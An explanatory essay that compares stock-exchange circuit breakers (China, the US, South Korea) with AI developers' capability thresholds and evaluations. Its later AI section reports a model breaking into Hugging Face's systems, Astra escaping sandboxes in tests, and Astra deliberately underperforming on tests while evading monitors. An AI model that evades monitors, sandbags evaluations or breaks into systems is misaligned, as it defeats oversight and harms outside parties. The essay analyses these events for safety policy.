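The exchanges raised the threshold after one halt that seemed needless, then lowered it after one crash that did not trigger a halt. US tornado forecasters did much the same after 2011. One event can reveal a flaw in a rule, such as a time limit in the wrong place, but it can't show how often the trigger will be wrong.

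### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading ended for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5% by the early afternoon, and down 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming after the pause. On 7 January it was down 5% less than 15 minutes after the opening, and down 7% a minute or two after the pause ended. The market traded for only about 15 minutes that day. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, which had been in force for four trading days, and blamed a "magnet effect".

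The magnet effect is the claim that prices move faster as they approach a trading-halt threshold because traders hurry to act before the halt. The Chinese rule gave traders good reason to hurry, because another fall of two percentage points after the first pause would end trading for the day, and anyone who hadn't sold would have to wait until the next day. In the US version, the second threshold is six percentage points beyond the first and brings only another 15-minute pause.

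The thresholds were also very low for such a volatile market. The CSI 300 had closed down 5% or more on about ten days in 2015, and on about half of those it fell at least 7%. So even without a magnet effect, designers should have expected a 5% fall to reach 7% quite often, and it would not be surprising if two out of two did. The speed of the second fall is better evidence of a magnet effect, but investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. There was also no similar Chinese market without a circuit breaker for comparison.

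### Does a threshold pull prices towards it?

By the cost-loss rule, a trader who must sell today should sell sooner, even at a worse price, once a halt is likely enough. As the price falls toward the threshold, a halt becomes more likely, so more people sell, which pushes the price closer still. But bargain hunters may step in, and the prospect of a pause may reassure some traders.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models the effects of a circuit breaker on two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the optimists can sell as prices fall, which keeps them from losing more than they own. They can't sell once it closes, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money by the time trading halts. The pessimists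 will buy those shares only if the price falls to what they think the shares are worth.

Investors in the model anticipate this, so as the price nears the threshold, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the circuit breaker. A halt leaves people worse off on balance if they trade mainly to share risks, but it can protect them from their own trades if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

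The paper also implies that a regulator who counts how often the market fell 7% before there was a circuit breaker will underestimate how often a 7% circuit breaker will fire. Unlike a tornado warning, a circuit breaker changes the behaviour of what it monitors.

The size of the effect in real markets is less clear. A fast fall in prices before a halt is weak evidence of the effect, because prices that get close to the threshold are usually falling fast already. A researcher has to estimate how prices would have moved at the same point with no threshold ahead.

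Several studies have found a magnet effect. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, examined shares in Taiwan, where prices could move no more than 7% in a day. Prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so towards the lower limit was weak. The study therefore gives little support to people who cite the magnet effect as a reason not to halt a falling market. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) around the halts of October 1997 and found signs that traders had brought their trades forward.

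Other studies have found no magnet effect. In *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?* (1997), Arak and Cook found that prices of US Treasury bond futures were, if anything, slightly more likely to turn back near a limit. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) had an unusually good comparison, because the Osaka and Singapore exchanges traded futures on the same Japanese share index, but Osaka had tighter limits. Osaka's prices were not drawn towards its limits, though some trading moved to Singapore as they approached. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction lasting about five minutes.

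These results may be compatible. A trader has little reason to rush if the halt will last five minutes, or if another market will stay open. In China, the second halt lasted until the next day and traders had nowhere else to sell most of the shares. This explanation fits the theory, but it rests on a handful of markets that differ in many other ways. Most of the studies concern limits on single shares or futures, and market-wide halts are too rare to analyze with the same kind of statistics.

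A designer who worries about a magnet effect therefore has options besides raising the first threshold, such as shortening the halt or moving the next threshold further away.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US thresholds of 2012 went untested until the crash of March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days. The times and closing figures in the table come from the NYSE's account of the halts in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2021).

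| Date in March 2020 | Time the index reached −7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanism mostly worked. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. The options exchanges cancelled around 5,000 trades that went through after the halts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where futures on the index trade, learned of the halt on a conference call and had to stop futures trading by hand, so futures traded for about a minute longer.

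On the three mornings when the halt came early, S&P 500 futures had already hit another trigger overnight, the CME's 5% limit on falls outside normal trading hours. Traders could tell from the futures that shares would open at least 5% lower, but not how much lower. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auction. The CME has since widened its overnight limit to 7%.

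The exchanges considered exempting the first minutes of the trading day from the circuit breaker. They decided against it, partly because they saw no simple way to do it and partly because markets are usually most volatile at the opening, when protection may be most useful.

### How the exchanges defended 7%

After the halts, a working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied whether 7% was still the right threshold. It found that the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7% during the day only 16 times since 1962, including the four in March 2020. That is about one trading day in 900. Since the 2012 rules on individual shares took effect, the index had fallen 6% or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

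These figures show that the trigger fires rarely, an advantage over the points thresholds of the 1990s, but they don't show that it fires on the right days. To show that, the working group would have had to say which of the 16 falls were disorderly enough to need a halt, and how many smaller falls also needed one. Most of the 16 happened when the market had no 7% threshold, so if there is a magnet effect, the figures understate how often such a threshold would fire.

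In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended raising the first threshold from 7% to 10%. It cited China, where selling had increased as the market's fall approached 7%, a pattern known as the magnet effect. The working group replied that the US halts of March 2020 showed no such effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.07%, short of the 7% threshold. After each halt it kept falling, to a different low each time, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold without reaching it.

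The two near misses are fair evidence against a strong magnet effect. The different lows after the halts are much less relevant, because the effect is supposed to speed up price movements towards a threshold, not hold prices there afterwards. On three of the four days, there were less than six minutes of trading before the halt, so only 18 March, when prices fell for about two hours before the decline reached 7%, gave much opportunity to observe prices approaching the threshold.

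The NYSE also argued that the halts had calmed the market, because second-to-second changes in share prices became smaller or stabilised after trading resumed. The SEC found this inconclusive. US prices normally move most at the opening and then settle, so the same pattern would have appeared on many days without a halt. Three halts came so close to the opening that there was no earlier trading to compare. Volatility also seemed to rise in some shares after trading resumed, but the SEC did not think the data could show whether the halts had caused that either.

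The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no harm. For example, the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was close to the January 2020 level. The SEC approved the thresholds permanently in March 2022.

In terms of the cost-loss rule, the SEC had evidence that *C*, the cost of a halt, was low, but almost none about *e*, the share of the loss that a halt prevents. A low cost is a good reason to keep a trigger that may help, but without an estimate of *e*, nobody can calculate whether 7% is better than 6% or 10%. The strongest argument for 7% was probably that traders had just learned how it worked and changing it would create new uncertainty.

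The third threshold, a 20% fall, has no record. Reaching it closes the market for the rest of the day, and according to the theory, this kind of halt is the most likely to produce a rush to sell. The working group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect at this threshold because the index had not come close to it.

### When the exchanges must look again

From 2012 to 2022 the thresholds were officially a pilot programme, so the exchanges had to ask for an extension whenever the pilot was due to expire. Making the rule permanent removed that regular occasion to reconsider the thresholds. The SEC had questioned the NYSE's original proposal because it did not provide for continuing assessment of the design, and the NYSE then added a provision for it. Other exchanges were to adopt the same rules.

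| What happens | What the exchanges must do |
|---|---|
| A circuit breaker stops trading | Analyse it and send the SEC a report with recommendations within six months |
| The market falls more than 5% without a halt | Review the event, and send a report only if they recommend a change |
| An exchange changes how it reopens after a halt | The same |

The 5% rule is itself a trigger, with a lower threshold and a much less disruptive response. It is useful because it makes the exchanges examine days when the circuit breaker did not fire. An agency that studies only its alarms will learn about false alarms but not about misses. The rule would have required a review of the Flash Crash.

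The rule applied in April 2025, after President Trump announced high tariffs on imports. The S&P 500 closed almost 6% lower on 4 April, and on 10 April it was down more than 6% for part of the day. No report on either fall appears to be public. The exchanges may still have met their duty, since a review that recommends no change doesn't have to produce a report. But outsiders can't tell whether the exchanges carefully decided to keep the 7% threshold or never considered it. A one-page public note after every review would take little work and solve this.

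Reviews after dramatic days would also have missed the problem of the early 1990s, when nothing dramatic happened but the rising market made the thresholds, which were fixed in points, equal to smaller and smaller percentage declines. The annual check that the SEC proposed in 1997 would have been better suited to finding this problem. Since the two kinds of review reveal different faults, a trigger's owner would do well to have both.

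Neither kind replaces checking the indicator itself. The circuit breaker depends on one company's calculation of the S&P 500. Three data centres compute the index separately, which protects against a power cut, but all three could repeat an error in the method. The NYSE acknowledged that there was no completely independent backup. The company told the exchanges it planned to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

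### South Korea in 2026: a percentage that fires too often

US regulators set the thresholds as percentages so that rising prices would not make the circuit breakers easier to trigger. South Korea's experience in 2026 shows that a percentage threshold can also become easier or harder to trigger over time, because how unusual a given fall is depends on how volatile the market is.

Besides a circuit breaker, South Korea has a milder trigger called a sidecar. It fires when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large Korean companies, move 5% or more from the previous close in either direction and stay there for a minute. For the next five minutes, the exchange restricts program trading, in which computers buy or sell baskets of shares at once. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that only program orders in the direction of the move have to wait,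 and individual investors can trade as usual. The aim is to stop a sudden move in futures prices from spreading to share prices.

*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) dates the current rules to 2001. The main KOSPI market had 49 sidecars in 2026 by 23 September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Two months later the 2026 total had reached 62, more than the 60 in the previous 24 years combined, according to Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). Sidecars were therefore triggered on more than one trading day in four.

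This can happen without any change in the rule. Suppose daily price changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%. A move of at least 5%, up or down, occurs about once in 1,200 days. If the standard deviation doubles to 3%, it occurs about once in ten days. The contrast would be smaller in a real market, but a moderate rise in volatility can still make a rare alarm routine.

South Korea's full circuit breaker has also tripped often. On 6 November the exchange stopped trading in KOSPI shares for 20 minutes after the index fell more than 8%, three minutes into the trading day. This was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The ten may include halts on the smaller Kosdaq market, which had one on 15 October, as The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's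 sharp increase* (2026) reports.

Critics of the sidecar point out that on 28 and 29 July shares kept falling after it fired, until the circuit breaker stopped the whole market. They also say that a five-minute pause is too short to change investors' minds, and that orders may pile up during the pause and then arrive all at once. Lee also reports a fear that investors rush to trade as the market nears the threshold (the magnet effect). In the column *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, business professor Seo (2026) adds the cry-wolf argument that investors may come to treat an alarm that rings every other day as everyday noise.

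*"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (Park, 2026) reports that the exchange has ruled out abolishing the sidecar for now but is open to improving it. The exchange says the sidecar exists to keep shocks in the futures market from passing to shares. This is a good reply to the complaint about July, because a five-minute pause in program trading would not stop a general sell-off. The cry-wolf argument is also weaker here than for a tornado warning, because the exchange enforces the pause whether or not investors take it seriously.

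Together, the 62 alarms suspended some program trading for about five hours in nearly eleven months. That is a small disruption, so the number of alarms doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold is too low. The more serious problem is that the exchange hasn't shown that the rule helps. Im notes that a brief mismatch between futures and share prices, or one very large order, can also trigger the rule when the market isn't under threat.

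Regulators could tie the threshold to recent volatility. A threshold of four standard deviations would be 6% in the calmer market above and 12% in the more volatile one. Alarms would stay rare, but the trigger would be least sensitive when losses were largest. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect something abnormal, such as a faulty trading program, but much less so if the harm depends on the size of the fall, as it does for investors who have borrowed to buy shares.

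The United States introduced a version of the sidecar in 1988 and scrapped it in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with how prices are set. Hong Kong instead lets trading in a major share continue for five minutes within a price band after a sudden move. The band still gives traders time to think while they keep buying and selling.

Unlike US exchanges, South Korea has had enough alarms to test its rule. Researchers could compare the 62 occasions when the sidecar was triggered with others when futures moved almost 5%, or stayed past 5% for less than a minute. If share prices afterwards followed futures just as closely in both groups, there would be little case for the sidecar. A magnet effect could distort the comparison, but faster trading as futures neared 5% would itself be useful evidence.

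The threshold was still 5% for one minute on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The sidecar that day was the second in two trading sessions, and another followed two days later.

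## How sensitive AI developers have made their capability thresholds

AI developers have had far fewer alarms to learn from than stock exchanges have, and nobody knows for certain whether the first two were right. A capability threshold is a developer's commitment to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, once it has a specified dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such thresholds, mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

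An alarm from a capability threshold is correct if the model has the capability, whether or not anyone misuses it. A year without attacks therefore doesn't show that the alarm was false, especially since the safeguards may have prevented them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one is for new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

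None of these definitions includes a number. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Whoever interprets the wording can therefore change the trigger's sensitivity enormously without editing the definition.

### Acting when nobody can rule the capability out

A developer can make a trigger sensitive by acting unless there is good evidence of safety. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, a model needed stricter safeguards unless Anthropic had finished assessing it and found its capabilities "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI used a similar standard in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability in a new model.

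However, "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. If the chance were 5%, two developers could both truthfully say that they can't rule the capability out, but under the cost-loss rule one might need to act and the other to wait, depending on how bad each considers a miss.

Evidence that rules out a capability is also getting harder to obtain. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

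OpenAI has a more precise rule for monitoring its own research. If an automated monitor raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The deadline stops people from investigating indefinitely while the activity continues.

### Early-warning tests and the time between them

A developer can also set its tests to fire before a model reaches the real threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these lower settings "alert thresholds". They should flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When one fires, Google assesses how close the model is and plans a response. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may simply reset the alert threshold.

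Resetting a threshold makes sense if an old test has become too easy to be informative, but it also lets a company remove an inconvenient alarm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the latest version of the framework an improvement, partly because it adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. Its main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

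The gap between the early-warning test and the real threshold has to allow for how much a model can improve before the next test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic was to test again after each fourfold increase, and to set the tests to trigger when a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold. If a model almost triggered one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold.

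Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it couldn't measure the buffer with confidence using its methods. It also lengthened the maximum time between tests from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the three-month interval made teams test often instead of testing well. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, that might have revealed more ability. Testing well every six months may well catch more than testing poorly every three, but only if models don't improve too much between tests.

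The current schedules depend more on releases. Google assesses a new leading model before first releasing it, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities that might undermine the original assessment. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research, it gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

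### What a developer must do when a threshold fires

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing the model.

Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with plans for itself and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

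The current policy is also a weaker precommitment because it doesn't specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic explains that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change often. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

### The main decisions so far

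| Date | Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical and biological weapons, lower level | Undecided; added safeguards as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry, High | No definitive evidence; treated it as High anyway |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Automated AI research | Not crossed, but hard to rule out |
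| August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity, Critical | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity, Critical | Crossed |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Chemical and biological weapons, higher level | Not crossed |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these safeguards although its previous model didn't need them, because it expected a model soon would. Anthropic said acting early let it refine the safeguards before they became necessary, and that it might remove them if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

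OpenAI's decision two months later was about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been very close to the High threshold. Each new model improved only slightly on the last, but several small improvements together could bring a model over it.

The test results were mixed. The agent was no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It handled faulty laboratory protocols better than the other models but worse than the median expert. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while an earlier model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it would be most useful to graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also found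 that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who conceded that the company couldn't be sure of the danger but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without strong safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a model for other developers.

OpenAI's point about small improvements applies to any trigger of this kind. A developer who compares each model only with the one before may never see a jump large enough to act on. Comparing with a fixed point in the past avoids this. Anthropic now defines its higher weapons threshold relative to a world with only the best models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

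### Astra and Mythos 5.2

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level.

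Unlike the alarms of 2025, this alarm led to a clear answer. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. It had also found and used two unknown flaws in a test meant to cover only known ones. OpenAI released the model with additional safeguards two days after the report.

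In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher weapons threshold. It had reworded that threshold in May to better match the danger it had in mind. Improving a definition is reasonable, but doing it while a company's models are approaching the threshold invites suspicion. The company could address that suspicion by reporting whether a new model would have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

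Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. The threshold now requires the overall pace of AI progress to double, or AI to replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year. Under the July revision, the first condition isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same. On this reading, the trigger is less sensitive than one that measured AI's own contribution.

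### Were the alarms of 2025 false?

The best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

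The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave the AI users wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is good evidence against a very large effect. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. But so few people succeeded that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Its 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which would have meant about 17% instead of 6.6%. If AI had doubled people's odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

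Other results suggest that AI helped. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, though leaving out the rest makes the comparison less reliable. The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

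The trial measured the effect on an average student working alone, but the danger comes mainly from unusually capable or determined people. OpenAI's experts had said that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. In other ways, participants had easier work than an attacker would, because they already had a laboratory and materials and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

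The study bears more directly on Anthropic's alarm than on OpenAI's, because participants could use Claude Opus 4, while ChatGPT agent is not on the list of models they had. The nearest equivalents were OpenAI's o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5.

The developers never said whether the threshold means that most novices could succeed or that a few more would succeed than before. Both alarms were probably false under the first meaning, but nobody knows whether they were false under the second. Under Anthropic's rule at the time, an alarm was also justified if the company hadn't shown that the model was far below the threshold, and the trial doesn't contradict that justification. For now, both alarms should be recorded separately as unclear cases.

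An alarm can also be early rather than false. By August 2026 OpenAI was treating even the models it gave to ordinary ChatGPT users as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's policy still promises protections at least as strong as those of May 2025. If a model crossed the threshold in the meantime, the safeguards were already in place. But treating a model as High is still a precaution, so the later classifications don't confirm the first one. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer models could do, so their trial is no reason to remove the safeguards now.

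### The charge of crying wolf

Complaints about exaggerated warnings go back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. Critics accused OpenAI of overstating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

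OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages without having stated in advance what a model would have to do before it held one back, so it wasn't applying a capability threshold. The lack of a stated criterion made its warning about the model hard to test and easy to mock. The staged release did little harm and gave researchers some months to study the risks. But people who remember how harmless GPT-2 turned out to be have some reason to discount OpenAI's later warnings.

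The suspicion of marketing is also reasonable, since customers can take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first at the Critical level. But OpenAI also delayed parts of the model's development and release, which a company that only wanted publicity would not have needed to do. The previously unknown software flaws that Astra found are also better evidence than a company's opinion, because the people who maintain the software can check them.

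A loss of credibility would do less damage to a developer's safeguards, because the developer applies them whether or not the public believes the warning. It matters more when the developer wants others to act, for example when it asks governments to regulate or competitors to adopt the same precautions. Developers can protect their credibility by admitting uncertainty, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025, because it is hard to prove later that a company was wrong to say it didn't know whether a model was dangerous.

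### The danger of a sudden step

The opposite criticism is that the tests will raise the alarm too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. An early-warning test works only if models improve gradually enough that one falls between the alert level and the real threshold. In 2024, Anthropic judged that missing the sixfold buffer posed little risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

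OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some support to this worry. OpenAI had rated its previous leading model High, and after only a few days of testing Astra, it could no longer rule out Critical. By then staff were already using Astra in ways that didn't meet the stricter security rules, and OpenAI had to pause that work. The Critical level calls for safeguards during development, so the alarm came somewhat late for that purpose, though well before release.

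Serious harm can also come from a model below the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, so the model that broke in had not triggered that threshold. OpenAI is rewriting its framework.

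Tests can miss a capability even when it develops gradually. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts or tools might bring out more ability. It also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. If a model did this unprompted, lowering the alert threshold would not help much, because the model could score lower still.

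If AI progress outpaces Google's safety margin, the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds, which would cause more of the false alarms that the first group of critics complain about.

### What a needless alarm costs

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include automatic filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the filters add a "moderate" amount of computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model. These controls have some value even if the model is less dangerous than feared, because theft would also be a commercial loss.

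The response to Astra took much more time and computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The company's new monitoring uses additional computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted much of this response, including the two-week pause, so not all of it can be attributed to the threshold. The Astra finding led OpenAI to extend the monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and to pause work that didn't meet the new security rules.

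False alarms also affect users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when a company runs the model through its own software, the task stops.

A needless alarm probably does more harm in cybersecurity than in biology. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers, so restricting a model can delay repairs. Under the cost-loss rule, this is a reason either to require stronger evidence before restricting a model's cybersecurity skills or to make the restriction less harmful. OpenAI chose the second option, giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced skills first and then extending access to more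 defenders.
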